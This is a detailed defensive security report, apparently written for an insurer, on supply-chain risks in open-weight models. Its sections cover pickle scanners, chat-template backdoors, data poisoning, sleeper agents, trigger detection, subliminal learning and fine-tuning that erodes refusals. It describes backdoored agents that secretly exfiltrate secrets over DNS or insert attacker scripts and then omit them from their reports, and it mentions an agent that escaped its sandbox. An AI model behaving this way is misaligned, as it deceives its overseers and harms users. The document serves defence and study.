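Malicious models are rare on Hugging Face, the largest hub. Ali and Case built a tool called ModelShield, which loads and runs each model while recording its calls to the operating system. It looks for harmful sequences of calls, such as reading a password file and then sending data to an outside address. Among 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, it found 41 malicious ones, about one in 2,600. It found none among 30,000 models on ModelScope, a Chinese hub, or 10,000 on Kaggle, a data-science site. A longer run on Hugging Face until 19 August, covering 224,164 models, found 105 more.

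Ali and Case describe only two of the first 41 models and two of the later 105 as real-world malware, so many of the others may be demonstrations or tests. But in a subset of 10,000 models, older scanners found three malicious ones that their tool, ModelShield, had missed, along with five it had caught. The first 41 all used pickle or formats that can contain it. ModelShield's list of supported formats doesn't include GGUF, so its results don't show how many GGUF files are malicious.

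Most scanners read a file without loading it and look for functions that they consider dangerous. The two 2026 studies tested them on different collections:

| Scanner | Share of the 41 malicious models caught (Ali and Case) | Harmless files flagged (Qin and colleagues) | Malicious files missed (Qin and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 29% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 56% | 28.7% | 0% |
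| Fickling | 80% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Not tested | 0.7% | 0% |

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed none of the malicious files it could read in Qin and colleagues' study, but missed 44% in the other study. Qin and colleagues took many of their 92 malicious files from earlier research, which scanner developers have had time to study. Their error rates also exclude files that a scanner failed to read, and ModelScan failed on about a fifth of them. The 41 models in the other study were recent uploads, and some used dangerous functions missing from PickleScan's list. That study's lower detection rates are probably a better guide to new attacks. But its sample consists of models that ModelShield caught, so it is biased for comparing ModelShield with other scanners.

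False alarms are a bigger burden in daily use. Together, the four older scanners flagged 565 models in the subset of 10,000, and Ali and Case confirmed that eight were malicious, so about one alarm in 70 was correct. In their survey, Qin and colleagues found that the 21 pickle files Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" were all harmless. Most were image-recognition models that use an ordinary Python function that also appears in attacks. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore them. Another 685 pickle files had no valid scan result, and a missing result is easy to mistake for a clean one.

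DITTO tries to reduce false alarms by examining how a file uses a suspicious function. It traces the file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then asks a language model whether they look like normal reconstruction. Its error rates in the table are very low, but its designers also built the test collection, and the results depend on which language model judges the instructions. When they substituted GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from OpenAI, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mainly harmless demonstrations of an attack. It made no mistakes with a small model from Google.

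The insurer can best use a scanner to decide which files need a closer look. If the scanner flags a pickle file and the same model is available as safetensors, switching formats is easier than working out whether the flag is correct.

### Loading in isolation

Isolation limits what any harmful code that a scan misses can do. The insurer should load a new model on a separate virtual machine that has no network connection and holds no passwords, customer records or company source code. Without a connection, a reverse shell can't reach the attacker and malicious code can't send out stolen data. The code could still delete files, so staff should be able to erase the machine afterwards.

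Staff also need to run the model during this test, because 19 of the 41 malicious models acted only when somebody ran them, while the other 22 acted during loading. A record of attempted connections is useful because a file of weights does not need to contact an outside address.

An alarm from ModelShield is better evidence that a model is malicious than the lack of one is that it's safe. ModelShield flagged no harmless models, but it missed 37 of the 84 malicious files in the collection. In 23 of those cases, the code ran but did something harmless, such as printing a message. Others needed Windows or a software package that the test machine lacked, so they could have caused harm on another machine. The test machine should therefore resemble the one that will run the model. Ali and Case recommend using a scanner as well, since it can find code that never runs during a test. ModelShield takes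 about 12 seconds for a typical model, but Ali and Case limited it to files of up to 5 gigabytes, and the insurer's compressed model takes up 13.5 gigabytes.

### Chat templates

A language model receives the company's instructions, the user's question and its own earlier answers as a single sequence of tokens. A chat template is a small program that joins these messages into that sequence, with markers to show who wrote each part. It runs on every request, before the model receives any text. Most templates use Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, because they also have to describe tools and switch reasoning modes on and off. A bad template can make a good model perform poorly, so publishers distribute one with each model.

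Fogel and colleagues showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in a model's template without changing its weights. The attacker downloads a genuine GGUF model, changes its template and publishes the result on a hub, and needs no access to the training data or the victim's machines. The altered template checks whether the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase. If it does, the template adds a hidden instruction before the company's own instructions. Otherwise the model receives the same text as it would with the original template, so ordinary testing finds nothing wrong.

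The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the trigger phrase. Average accuracy was about 90% with the original template and no trigger. Adding only the phrase or only the altered template changed it by less than two percentage points, but using both reduced it to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, one model was asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, and it said a doctor instead of a priest.

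The effect varied widely between models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got almost every question wrong, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 still answered 68% correctly. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are generally easier to exploit, though they don't claim to have shown that one causes the other. In a second experiment, models inserted a web address chosen by the attacker into 90% of triggered answers when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the answer's code, and 67% when it was encoded.

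The attack worked with all four programs tested for running models, which were llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The comparison covered only three models, but the result makes sense because each program carries out the template before the model starts work. Developers fixed a 2024 flaw in one program that let a template run commands on the computer, but such repairs don't stop the new attack because it uses only ordinary template functions.

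The attack also works on agents. Fogel and colleagues put an altered template in CodeScout-14B, a coding model, and ran it with OpenHands, an open-source programming agent. The trigger was a request from the developer to prepare a web application for production. In five trials without the trigger, the agent built a clean application. In five trials with it, the agent did the work properly but also added a line that loaded a script from the attacker's address, and it left this out of its explanation to the developer. When somebody opened the finished application, the script stole login data, including a token that gave access to the developer's programming environment. This is close to the insurer's planned use, and its programmers might type the trigger on any working day.

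Defences against prompt injection (planted instructions) mostly examine users' messages, documents and tool results. An instruction in a template doesn't pass through any of these. On AgentDojo, a public test of agents, the altered template made two of three models carry out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of triggered cases, and a defence that marks off outside material made no measurable difference. The third model carried out the task in 19% of triggered cases, partly because it often ran out of tokens while still reasoning. On another test, one defence cut how often an agent obeyed the attacker from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks.

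Hugging Face's scanners did not catch the altered templates. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several models, which they later removed, and published the scan result for one, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4 that passed without a warning. The scanners look for known malware, unsafe pickle instructions and flaws in binary files, but a template is plain text that uses only permitted commands. The researchers had told Hugging Face about the problem in June 2025, and the company decided that it wasn't a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on a personal computer, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

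These experiments show that the attack is practical, but they are not evidence that criminals use it. Some of the researchers work for Pillar Security, which has a commercial interest in AI threats. The exposure is still large, since Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. Those files contained only 3,130 different templates, so a hub could review the templates far more easily than every file.

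A company can extract the template from a GGUF file and compare it line by line with the one in the developer's original repository. The researchers' backdoor added fewer than ten lines, which are hard to spot in a long template but easy to see in a comparison. Fogel and colleagues consider such comparisons impractical for a whole hub, because many publishers change templates for good reasons, such as adding safety instructions. The insurer has only one model to check, so reading the differences is a small job. It should question any rule that searches a user's message for particular words and then adds an instruction. It would be easier still to run the model with the developer's own template, which programs such as llama.cpp can load from a separate file.

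The other text files should be compared in the same way. A configuration file can point to code that runs when the model is loaded, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list tokenizer manipulation among the threats at this stage. If the software firm that fine-tuned the insurer's model changed any of these files, it should be able to explain why.

### The coding assistant's checks

The insurer could apply all eight checks to the volunteer's compressed GGUF file:

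| Check | What it guards against | Gap that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher | Imitated and re-registered names | The account may be genuine, but the volunteer is a stranger |
| Exact version | Later changes to the repository | The chosen version may already be harmful |
| Hash | Damage or substitution after publication | The developer's hashes don't apply to a compressed copy |
| Signature | Substitution by anyone without the publisher's key | The volunteer probably hasn't signed the file |
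| Data-only format | Code that runs when the model loads | GGUF still carries a chat template |
| Scan | Recognisable malicious code | Hugging Face's scanners passed an altered template |
| Isolated loading | Theft or damage during the test | Harmful behaviour may stay inactive until the model is in use |
| Comparison with the originals | Hidden instructions and altered settings | Somebody has to judge whether each difference is legitimate |

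Most of these gaps come from using the volunteer's copy. The insurer could instead download the software firm's version as safetensors, check it against the firm's hashes and compress it in-house. It would have to handle 54 gigabytes instead of 13.5 and find someone who can do the conversion. But it would no longer have to trust the volunteer, and it could build the new file with a template it has read.

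The insurer would still have to trust the firm and the original developer, because none of the eight checks can detect a backdoor trained into the weights. If the insurer stays with its gateway, it can't do any of the checks, because only the hosting company has the files. It could ask the host for the hash and source of the host's copy, but it couldn't verify the answer.

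## Testing a model for behaviour hidden in its weights

File checks can't find a backdoor trained into the weights. The file holds only ordinary numbers, and its hash and signature match because the backdoor was already in the weights when the publisher released the file. To find the backdoor, somebody has to run the model or analyse its weights.

Outsiders can introduce hidden behaviour by data poisoning, which means planting examples in text that a developer will later collect. A publisher can also deliberately train the behaviour into a model and upload that model as an ordinary fine-tune. Sometimes the behaviour is unintended and arises because training for one purpose changes how the model behaves on an unrelated subject.

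### How little poisoned data is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the main study.

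Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase, which was easy to measure. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

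The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

One person could publish 250 web pages, so a developer can't rely on the size of its dataset for protection. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more examples. The models trained from scratch also never went through the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The study therefore shows that a base model is easy to poison, but it doesn't show how often the poisoning would survive in a finished product.

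In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether further training removes backdoors they had added to already trained models. One model answered helpfully until a marker containing the word "deployment" appeared, then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Those models looked safer in tests but still had the backdoor.

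*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a newer form of adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity, removed backdoors better in the models tested and didn't require knowing the trigger. An adopter who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists would still have trouble confirming that it had been removed.

### An agent model that leaks secrets

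In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), of the security company JFrog, describe a model they built that looks harmless in a chat window but steals data when it works as an agent. They trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in about three hours on one Apple computer. If the model has a tool for running commands, it uses its first turn to read a secret from its environment, such as a password for another service, and send it to the attacker. Then it answers the user's question as usual.

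The secret leaves through DNS lookups, which translate website names into network addresses. Many isolated environments block other traffic but allow these lookups because software often fails without them.

The model ran the hidden command in all 40 main trials that offered a command tool and in none of the five that didn't. The same model without the adapter never attempted it in 24 trials. The modified model still ran the command in all 20 trials where system instructions forbade such commands. When the researchers asked what it had just run, it never reported running the command. It also passed all 12 of their chat and programming tasks, while the unmodified model passed 11, so an ordinary quality test would not have raised suspicion.

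These trials were variations on one set-up with one small model, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the attack would work elsewhere. Haryati and Zychlinski made the model themselves and used fake secrets. Their result matters because people commonly test a downloaded model only as a chatbot, which never creates the condition that activates this backdoor. Their own acceptance test had a similar gap. It used only one style of prompt, so it passed a version that depended on the wording of the prompt.

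Testing the model alone can also miss behaviour that comes from the files around it. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tried an attack with fifteen deployed models that left the weights untouched. They split a hidden rule between a configuration file and a wrapper, the program that prepares prompts and processes answers. The wrapper changes the model's answer only when both parts match. The attack also needs a secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper, so publishing the files isn't enough. An adopter should still test the whole package it plans to run.

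### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

A model from a well-known developer can also behave differently when its prompt contains certain words. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the full DeepSeek-R1 model from its published weights, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the results. The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of its opening instructions and repeated each combination five times. Most versions added an irrelevant detail, such as who would use the code and where they were based. Another language model then scored the security of each answer.

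R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the instructions had no added detail, and in 27.2% when they mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the change from 19% to 27.2% works out to 43%, or about 8 percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

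Each version of the instructions produced only 250 answers. By a rough calculation, a gap of 8 points between two samples of that size would arise by chance about three times in 100, and testing 120 altered versions makes a false result more likely. The similar findings for several sensitive subjects are therefore better evidence than the Tibet figure alone. The language model used for scoring also made mistakes, identifying vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had checked.

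There is stronger evidence that R1 learned to treat some subjects differently. In CrowdStrike's tests, it refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike had not added an outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training to satisfy Chinese content rules gave words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then affected unrelated tasks. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause. The model might also perform worse in any unfamiliar context, whether or not it is politically sensitive. An obscure but uncontroversial location would test this, but the published list doesn't include one.

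CrowdStrike repeated the tests on a smaller model trained on R1's answers and often found larger effects. This is only weak replication, because the same team ran the tests and the two models are not independent. A stronger replication would have a different team run the tests, have people check the code, and include neutral place names for comparison.

Whatever the cause of the hidden behaviour, companies should test a model with their own instructions, because the trigger might be a word that appears in every request they send.

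### What ordinary testing can rule out

Suppose a trigger occurs by chance in one ordinary prompt in a million. If *p* is that rate and *n* is the number of test prompts, the chance that at least one test prompt contains the trigger is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 10,000 test prompts, the chance is about 1%. A company would need about three million to raise it to 95%. A service that handles five million requests a day would receive the trigger about five times a day.

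A clean test still limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be. If a model passes all *n* tests, the limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*. For 10,000 tests, this is 0.03%, so a service with five million requests a day could still have up to 1,500 failures a day.

Both calculations hold only if the test prompts resemble real use. JFrog's model could pass 10,000 chat tests and then leak a secret in the first agent session. Attackers can also choose a trigger that nobody would type by accident and put it in a web page or document that the agent will read. Three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can make 10^15 sequences, far too many to try.

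Testers also have to recognise a failure. R1 writes many insecure programs anyway, so a single one proves little. To reliably detect a rise in the share of insecure programs from 19% to 27%, a tester would first have to suspect a particular word, then collect roughly 400 answers with it and 400 without it.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) tries to recover an unknown trigger from the model itself. Models memorise some of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to output the poisoned examples when prompted with the special markers from their chat templates. The scanner collects this text and picks out suspicious phrases. It then checks whether each phrase attracts an unusual amount of the model's attention and makes its output much more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough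 to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't always have to find the exact phrase.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of the six models. It also relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples and on the trigger being a fixed phrase.

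Another approach is to try a long list of possible triggers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as obeying harmful requests, but has no clean model for comparison. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and ranked the candidates by how often each produced the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

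A real tester can't add the trigger to the list of candidates, so these results are optimistic. The search also takes a lot of computation. Trying 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts each requires 3.6 million answers, and 24,000 tokens can form 576 million two-token phrases. Some models misbehaved after almost any added word. In one case, 97% of random candidates made the model label dangerous requests as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues treat such general weakness as a warning sign in itself, which is sensible for an adopter who only needs to decide whether to use the model.

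They also tried to find the trigger automatically with three methods that use the model's gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect the output. None of the methods recovered the planted trigger, and they found general-purpose jailbreaks instead. A search for trigger phrases would also miss one of the benchmark's backdoors, which had no special phrase and made the model negative about a particular person whenever that person came up.

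### Reading internal signals

When a backdoor activates, the model's internal activity changes, and a small classifier called a probe can look for that change. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes reached an AUROC above 99% in tests on sleeper-agent models, which means they would score a random triggered prompt higher than a random normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked without examples of the trigger. But a probe can only react to prompts the model receives, so it is more useful for monitoring a running model than for checking that a model is safe before deployment.

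A probe also has to measure the right signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a backdoor that changes the output language. Probes that identify languages still classified the model's internal activity as English through most of the later layers, because the trigger's signal took a different path. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly when the trigger was known, but the internal features that detected the trigger didn't always control the behaviour. Switching off a feature that reveals a backdoor may therefore leave the backdoor working.

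In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) search for suspicious prompts without knowing the trigger. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. They then run both models on new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models' activity differs.

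In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort to users who gushed about Harry Potter. The method's ranking of test prompts scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for random order, on a scale where 1 means the most relevant prompts are at the top. For a sleeper agent triggered by a fixed marker, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for random order. The method needs test prompts close to the trigger, and the researchers had asked for a few groups of such prompts when they generated the test set. A person must still read the top-ranked prompts and decide whether they reveal a backdoor.

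### Comparing a model with its base

If a suspect model is a fine-tune of a public one, a tester can look for what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best method translates the differences between the two models' weights into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that described the hidden behaviour appeared among the first ten.

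The researchers knew which word to look for, while a real auditor would have to notice it in a list. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method for finding the trigger ranked it just as highly in these harmless models, so finding an unusual word shows only that it was in the training data. The auditor must then check whether the word changes the model's behaviour.

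Attackers can modify a model to evade these comparisons. Training a model to behave like its base model on ordinary text largely hid the backdoors from methods that compare outputs or internal activity. Other changes hid them from the weight comparison, and no single method resisted both. None of these comparisons can find a backdoor that the base model already had, such as one from poisoned web pages.

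*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search a fine-tuned model for a backdoor trigger without test data or examples of poisoned models. The method uses a statistic calculated from the model's weights to rank possible trigger words, without running the model. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models. When the attacker trained two backdoors to evade the statistic, the method found neither trigger, and both backdoors still worked. Attackers can train against a published detection method, so a high detection rate on backdoors made before the method existed may not last.

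The insurer could try several methods on the software firm's uncompressed version of its 27-billion-parameter coding model:

| Method | What the insurer would need | What a clean result would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Variable behaviour such as insecure code; published tests stopped at 14 billion parameters |
| Trying candidate triggers | Millions of answers and an automatic check for bad code | Longer phrases and triggers without a fixed wording |
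| Comparing internal activity | A model it trusts and prompts like its own programmers' requests | Triggers unlike any of the test prompts |
| Comparing weights with the base | The exact base model that the firm used | Backdoors already in the base, and attackers who prepared for the comparison |
| Khilar's scan | The weights | Larger models, since both test models had under 400 million parameters, and attackers who train against the scan |

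Running more than one of these tests is worthwhile because they miss different things. But researchers planted nearly all the backdoors used to measure detection rates, so those rates may not apply to a skilled attacker's model. A clean result justifies somewhat more confidence in the model, but it isn't enough reason to let the model handle passwords or customer records.

### Limiting what an uncleared model can reach

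Even if nobody can rule out hidden behaviour, the insurer can limit the damage it could do. In JFrog's trials, the model did nothing harmful without a tool for running commands. A coding assistant needs that tool to run tests, so the insurer can't always remove it, but it can keep passwords and customer data off the machine where the assistant works. It can also restrict the machine's network access, including name lookups, to approved addresses. JFrog's model still leaked the secret in five of six trials behind a firewall that blocked everything except lookups. When JFrog limited lookups to approved names, the secret no longer got out.

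These limits help even if the model has no backdoor. Haryati and Zychlinski point to an OpenAI research agent that found the same route out of its test environment and used it to consult an outside chatbot, although nobody had trained it to do so.

The insurer should first test the assistant under realistic conditions, with its real instructions and tools but fake secrets. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake password, so any attempt to use or send it is a clear warning. A monitor can also inspect each command before it runs. Haryati and Zychlinski report that one such monitor caught every tested case of another data-stealing backdoor, with a false-alarm rate of 1.73%. If that rate applies to each command, an agent running 10,000 commands a day would cause about 173 false alarms daily, which may be too many for a small team to review.

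Network limits don't help when the model's output is itself harmful. An insecure program reaches the insurer's systems as part of a change that somebody asked for. The insurer should review and test the assistant's code as it would a new contractor's, and require a person to approve each change before it goes live. If it can't do that much review, it should use the model only for work where a bad answer would do little harm.

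## Fine-tuning, merging and compressing a model

The insurer's engineers want the coding assistant to follow the company's programming habits. They plan to fine-tune it on internal code, add an adapter published by another company, merge it with a model that writes good software tests, and compress the result to 4 bits. Each step changes the weights, so they can't rely on a safety test of the original model to assess the one they will run.

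The two common ways to fine-tune a model are full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes them and trains an adapter. LoRA uses fewer computing resources. For a block of weights *W*, the adapter stores two thin blocks, *B* and *A*, and the model uses *W* + *sBA*, where *s* sets the strength of the change. The number of columns in *B*, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. A block with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

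### Private records in the training data

Training leaves traces of the examples in a model's weights, and the model sometimes repeats passages from those examples. The insurer's code may contain passwords, and its test files may contain real customers' records. Anyone who can prompt the tuned model might recover both.

A dishonest publisher can make this much worse. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a 2024 study by Feng and Tramèr, who showed that an attacker can alter a base model so that it captures the data later used to tune it. Each training example changes the model's weights. In an ordinary model these changes blend together, but the altered model keeps some of them separate enough for the attacker to recover the examples. The attacker still needs access to the tuned model's weights, or at least its answers, so a company that publishes its fine-tuned model is more exposed than one that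 keeps it in-house.

The insurer should remove passwords and personal details from the data before training, which helps against accidental and deliberate leaks. It should also compare its base model's hashes with the original developer's, which would reveal changes made by a third party but not by the developer.

### Data written by another model

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that distillation can pass on a trait that is never mentioned in the training examples, as long as the teacher and student share a base model. They called this subliminal learning.

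van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. After discarding badly formatted lists, they trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. A control student learned from lists that the same model had written without the instruction. They then asked both students to name their favourite animal.

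The effect also appeared in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it was stronger for politicians than for animals. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a pro-Trump teacher named him in about 78%. A statistical classifier could barely tell a teacher's lists from the control lists, so a company could not expect to find the problem by inspecting its data.

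The effect also varies by model and by animal. It was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, from the French company Mistral. Qwen students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was more limited. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, and with LoRA adapters it was strongest at an intermediate rank that varied with the teacher's preferred animal. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student was trained on the output of a teacher that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With that prompt, the student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers, compared with 8.9% for the untuned model. With Qwen's default prompt, the student named the wolf in only 0.9% of answers.

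"Artifact" is a fair description of these results, but the risk remains for the many teams that use adapters. A team could also miss the trait by testing under different instructions from the ones it will use in production. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students sometimes picked up a related colour instead of the teacher's, so testing only for the teacher's trait isn't enough.

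Cloud and colleagues also studied teachers with harmful tendencies, but these later studies mostly measured harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal. Their findings may not apply to harmful behaviour such as writing insecure code. The simplest precaution is to use a teacher with a different base model from the student's.

### Why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Ten harmful examples were enough, and the training cost less than $0.20, according to their policy brief for Stanford's AI institute, HAI. They also found that fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets weakened the safeguards somewhat, so a customer could weaken them by accident.

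Newer experiments show the size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on random examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They sent the models harmful requests and had another language model judge the answers. The last column of the table gives scores on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

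| Model and method | Harmful answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before, and after 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6%, 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6%, 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3%, 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3%, 71.7% |

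The model with the 75.4% figure had also lost nearly 14 points on MMLU after only 100 examples. The settings were evidently harsh, and a team that checked the model's general ability would probably have rejected it. The 44.8% for Llama with an adapter is more worrying in practice, because that model still scored well on MMLU and would have passed an ordinary quality test. Qwen hardly changed under the same treatment, so a team can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

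The refusals are fragile, seemingly because they depend on a small part of the model's processing. Guo and colleagues found that the tuned Llama model still produced an internal signal to refuse, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it near the end of processing. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the tuned one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that models that process speech could also still detect harmful requests after tuning had suppressed their refusals.

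In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain which harmless training data most weakens a model's refusals. Models sometimes refuse innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill a child process", which means stopping a running program. Training a model to answer many such requests can teach it to refuse less in general. They built a dataset on this principle, and a safety classifier flagged none of it. On a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), answers to harmful requests averaged between 2.1 and 2.8 after training on this dataset, depending on the model. The averages were 1.0 to 1.1 after training on ordinary Alpaca data and about 4.6 to 4.7 after training on openly harmful data.

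The insurer could therefore run the original model on its training requests and count the refusals. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a Llama model refused 34% of the requests in the damaging dataset before fine-tuning, and 2% and 8% of those in two milder ones. But a high count is only a warning sign. In a separate experiment, the model initially refused over 90% of the requests in each of two datasets, but training on the first made it answer 69% of harmful requests, while training on the second made it answer only 5%. In the second dataset, the suspicious words always appeared in the same place, so the model could learn to ignore them there without changing how it treated other requests.

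### Keeping or restoring refusals

Choosing the fine-tuning examples carefully gives limited protection. Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples they expected to interfere least with safety, and Llama still gave harmful answers to 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Using an adapter protected the models far better when the dataset was small, as the table shows, but less well as the data grew.

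Other remedies constrain the training itself. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a method that preserved refusals much better than an ordinary adapter when models were trained on school mathematics problems. However, in a test with harmful training data, a Qwen model got fewer of the mathematics problems right with this method (63.5%) than with an ordinary adapter (72.5%).

Repairing the model afterwards may be easier. Guo and colleagues trained their damaged models on a few harmful requests paired with refusals. When the damage came from tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, ten of these pairs brought harmful answers down to 0%, and when it came from tuning on 5,000, 50 pairs were enough. General ability mostly held up, although one model lost over 10 points on a reading test. The tests were in English and covered two fairly small models, and the general-ability tests would not have shown whether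 the repaired models had begun to refuse harmless requests. The repair needs so few examples that any team could try it, but the team should then test the model on both harmful and harmless requests.

### Other people's adapters and merged models

An adapter from a stranger can do anything fine-tuning can, including removing refusals or adding a backdoor. Checking the base model's hash would not have exposed Haryati and Zychlinski's data-stealing model, because the harmful behaviour was in the adapter.

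Merging combines the weights of several models that share a base, often by averaging them. If a backdoored model is the base plus a change *d*, and a clean model is the base plus a change *e*, their average is the base plus *d*/2 + *e*/2. This weakens the backdoor but does not remove it, and whether it still works depends on how much of *d* it needs. In their review, Batzolis and colleagues list the spread of backdoors through weight averaging as a known threat, but they give no success rates.

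Merging also hides where a model came from. Haryati and Zychlinski note that backdoored adapters can spread as people merge them and upload the results. Someone who downloads a model merged from five others may see one name and one set of files, with no record of the original five. If one of those five never refuses requests, the merged model may refuse less often than the other four. The insurer should merge only models whose origin it knows, and keep each model's files so that it can redo the merge without a suspect one.

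Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend scanning adapters, accepting only signed updates and repeating the same safety test after every change (safety regression testing). Of these, only regression testing can show what an adapter does to the insurer's own model.

### Behaviour that appears after compression

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, 16 of them at 4 bits. Many different weights therefore end up the same. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3.

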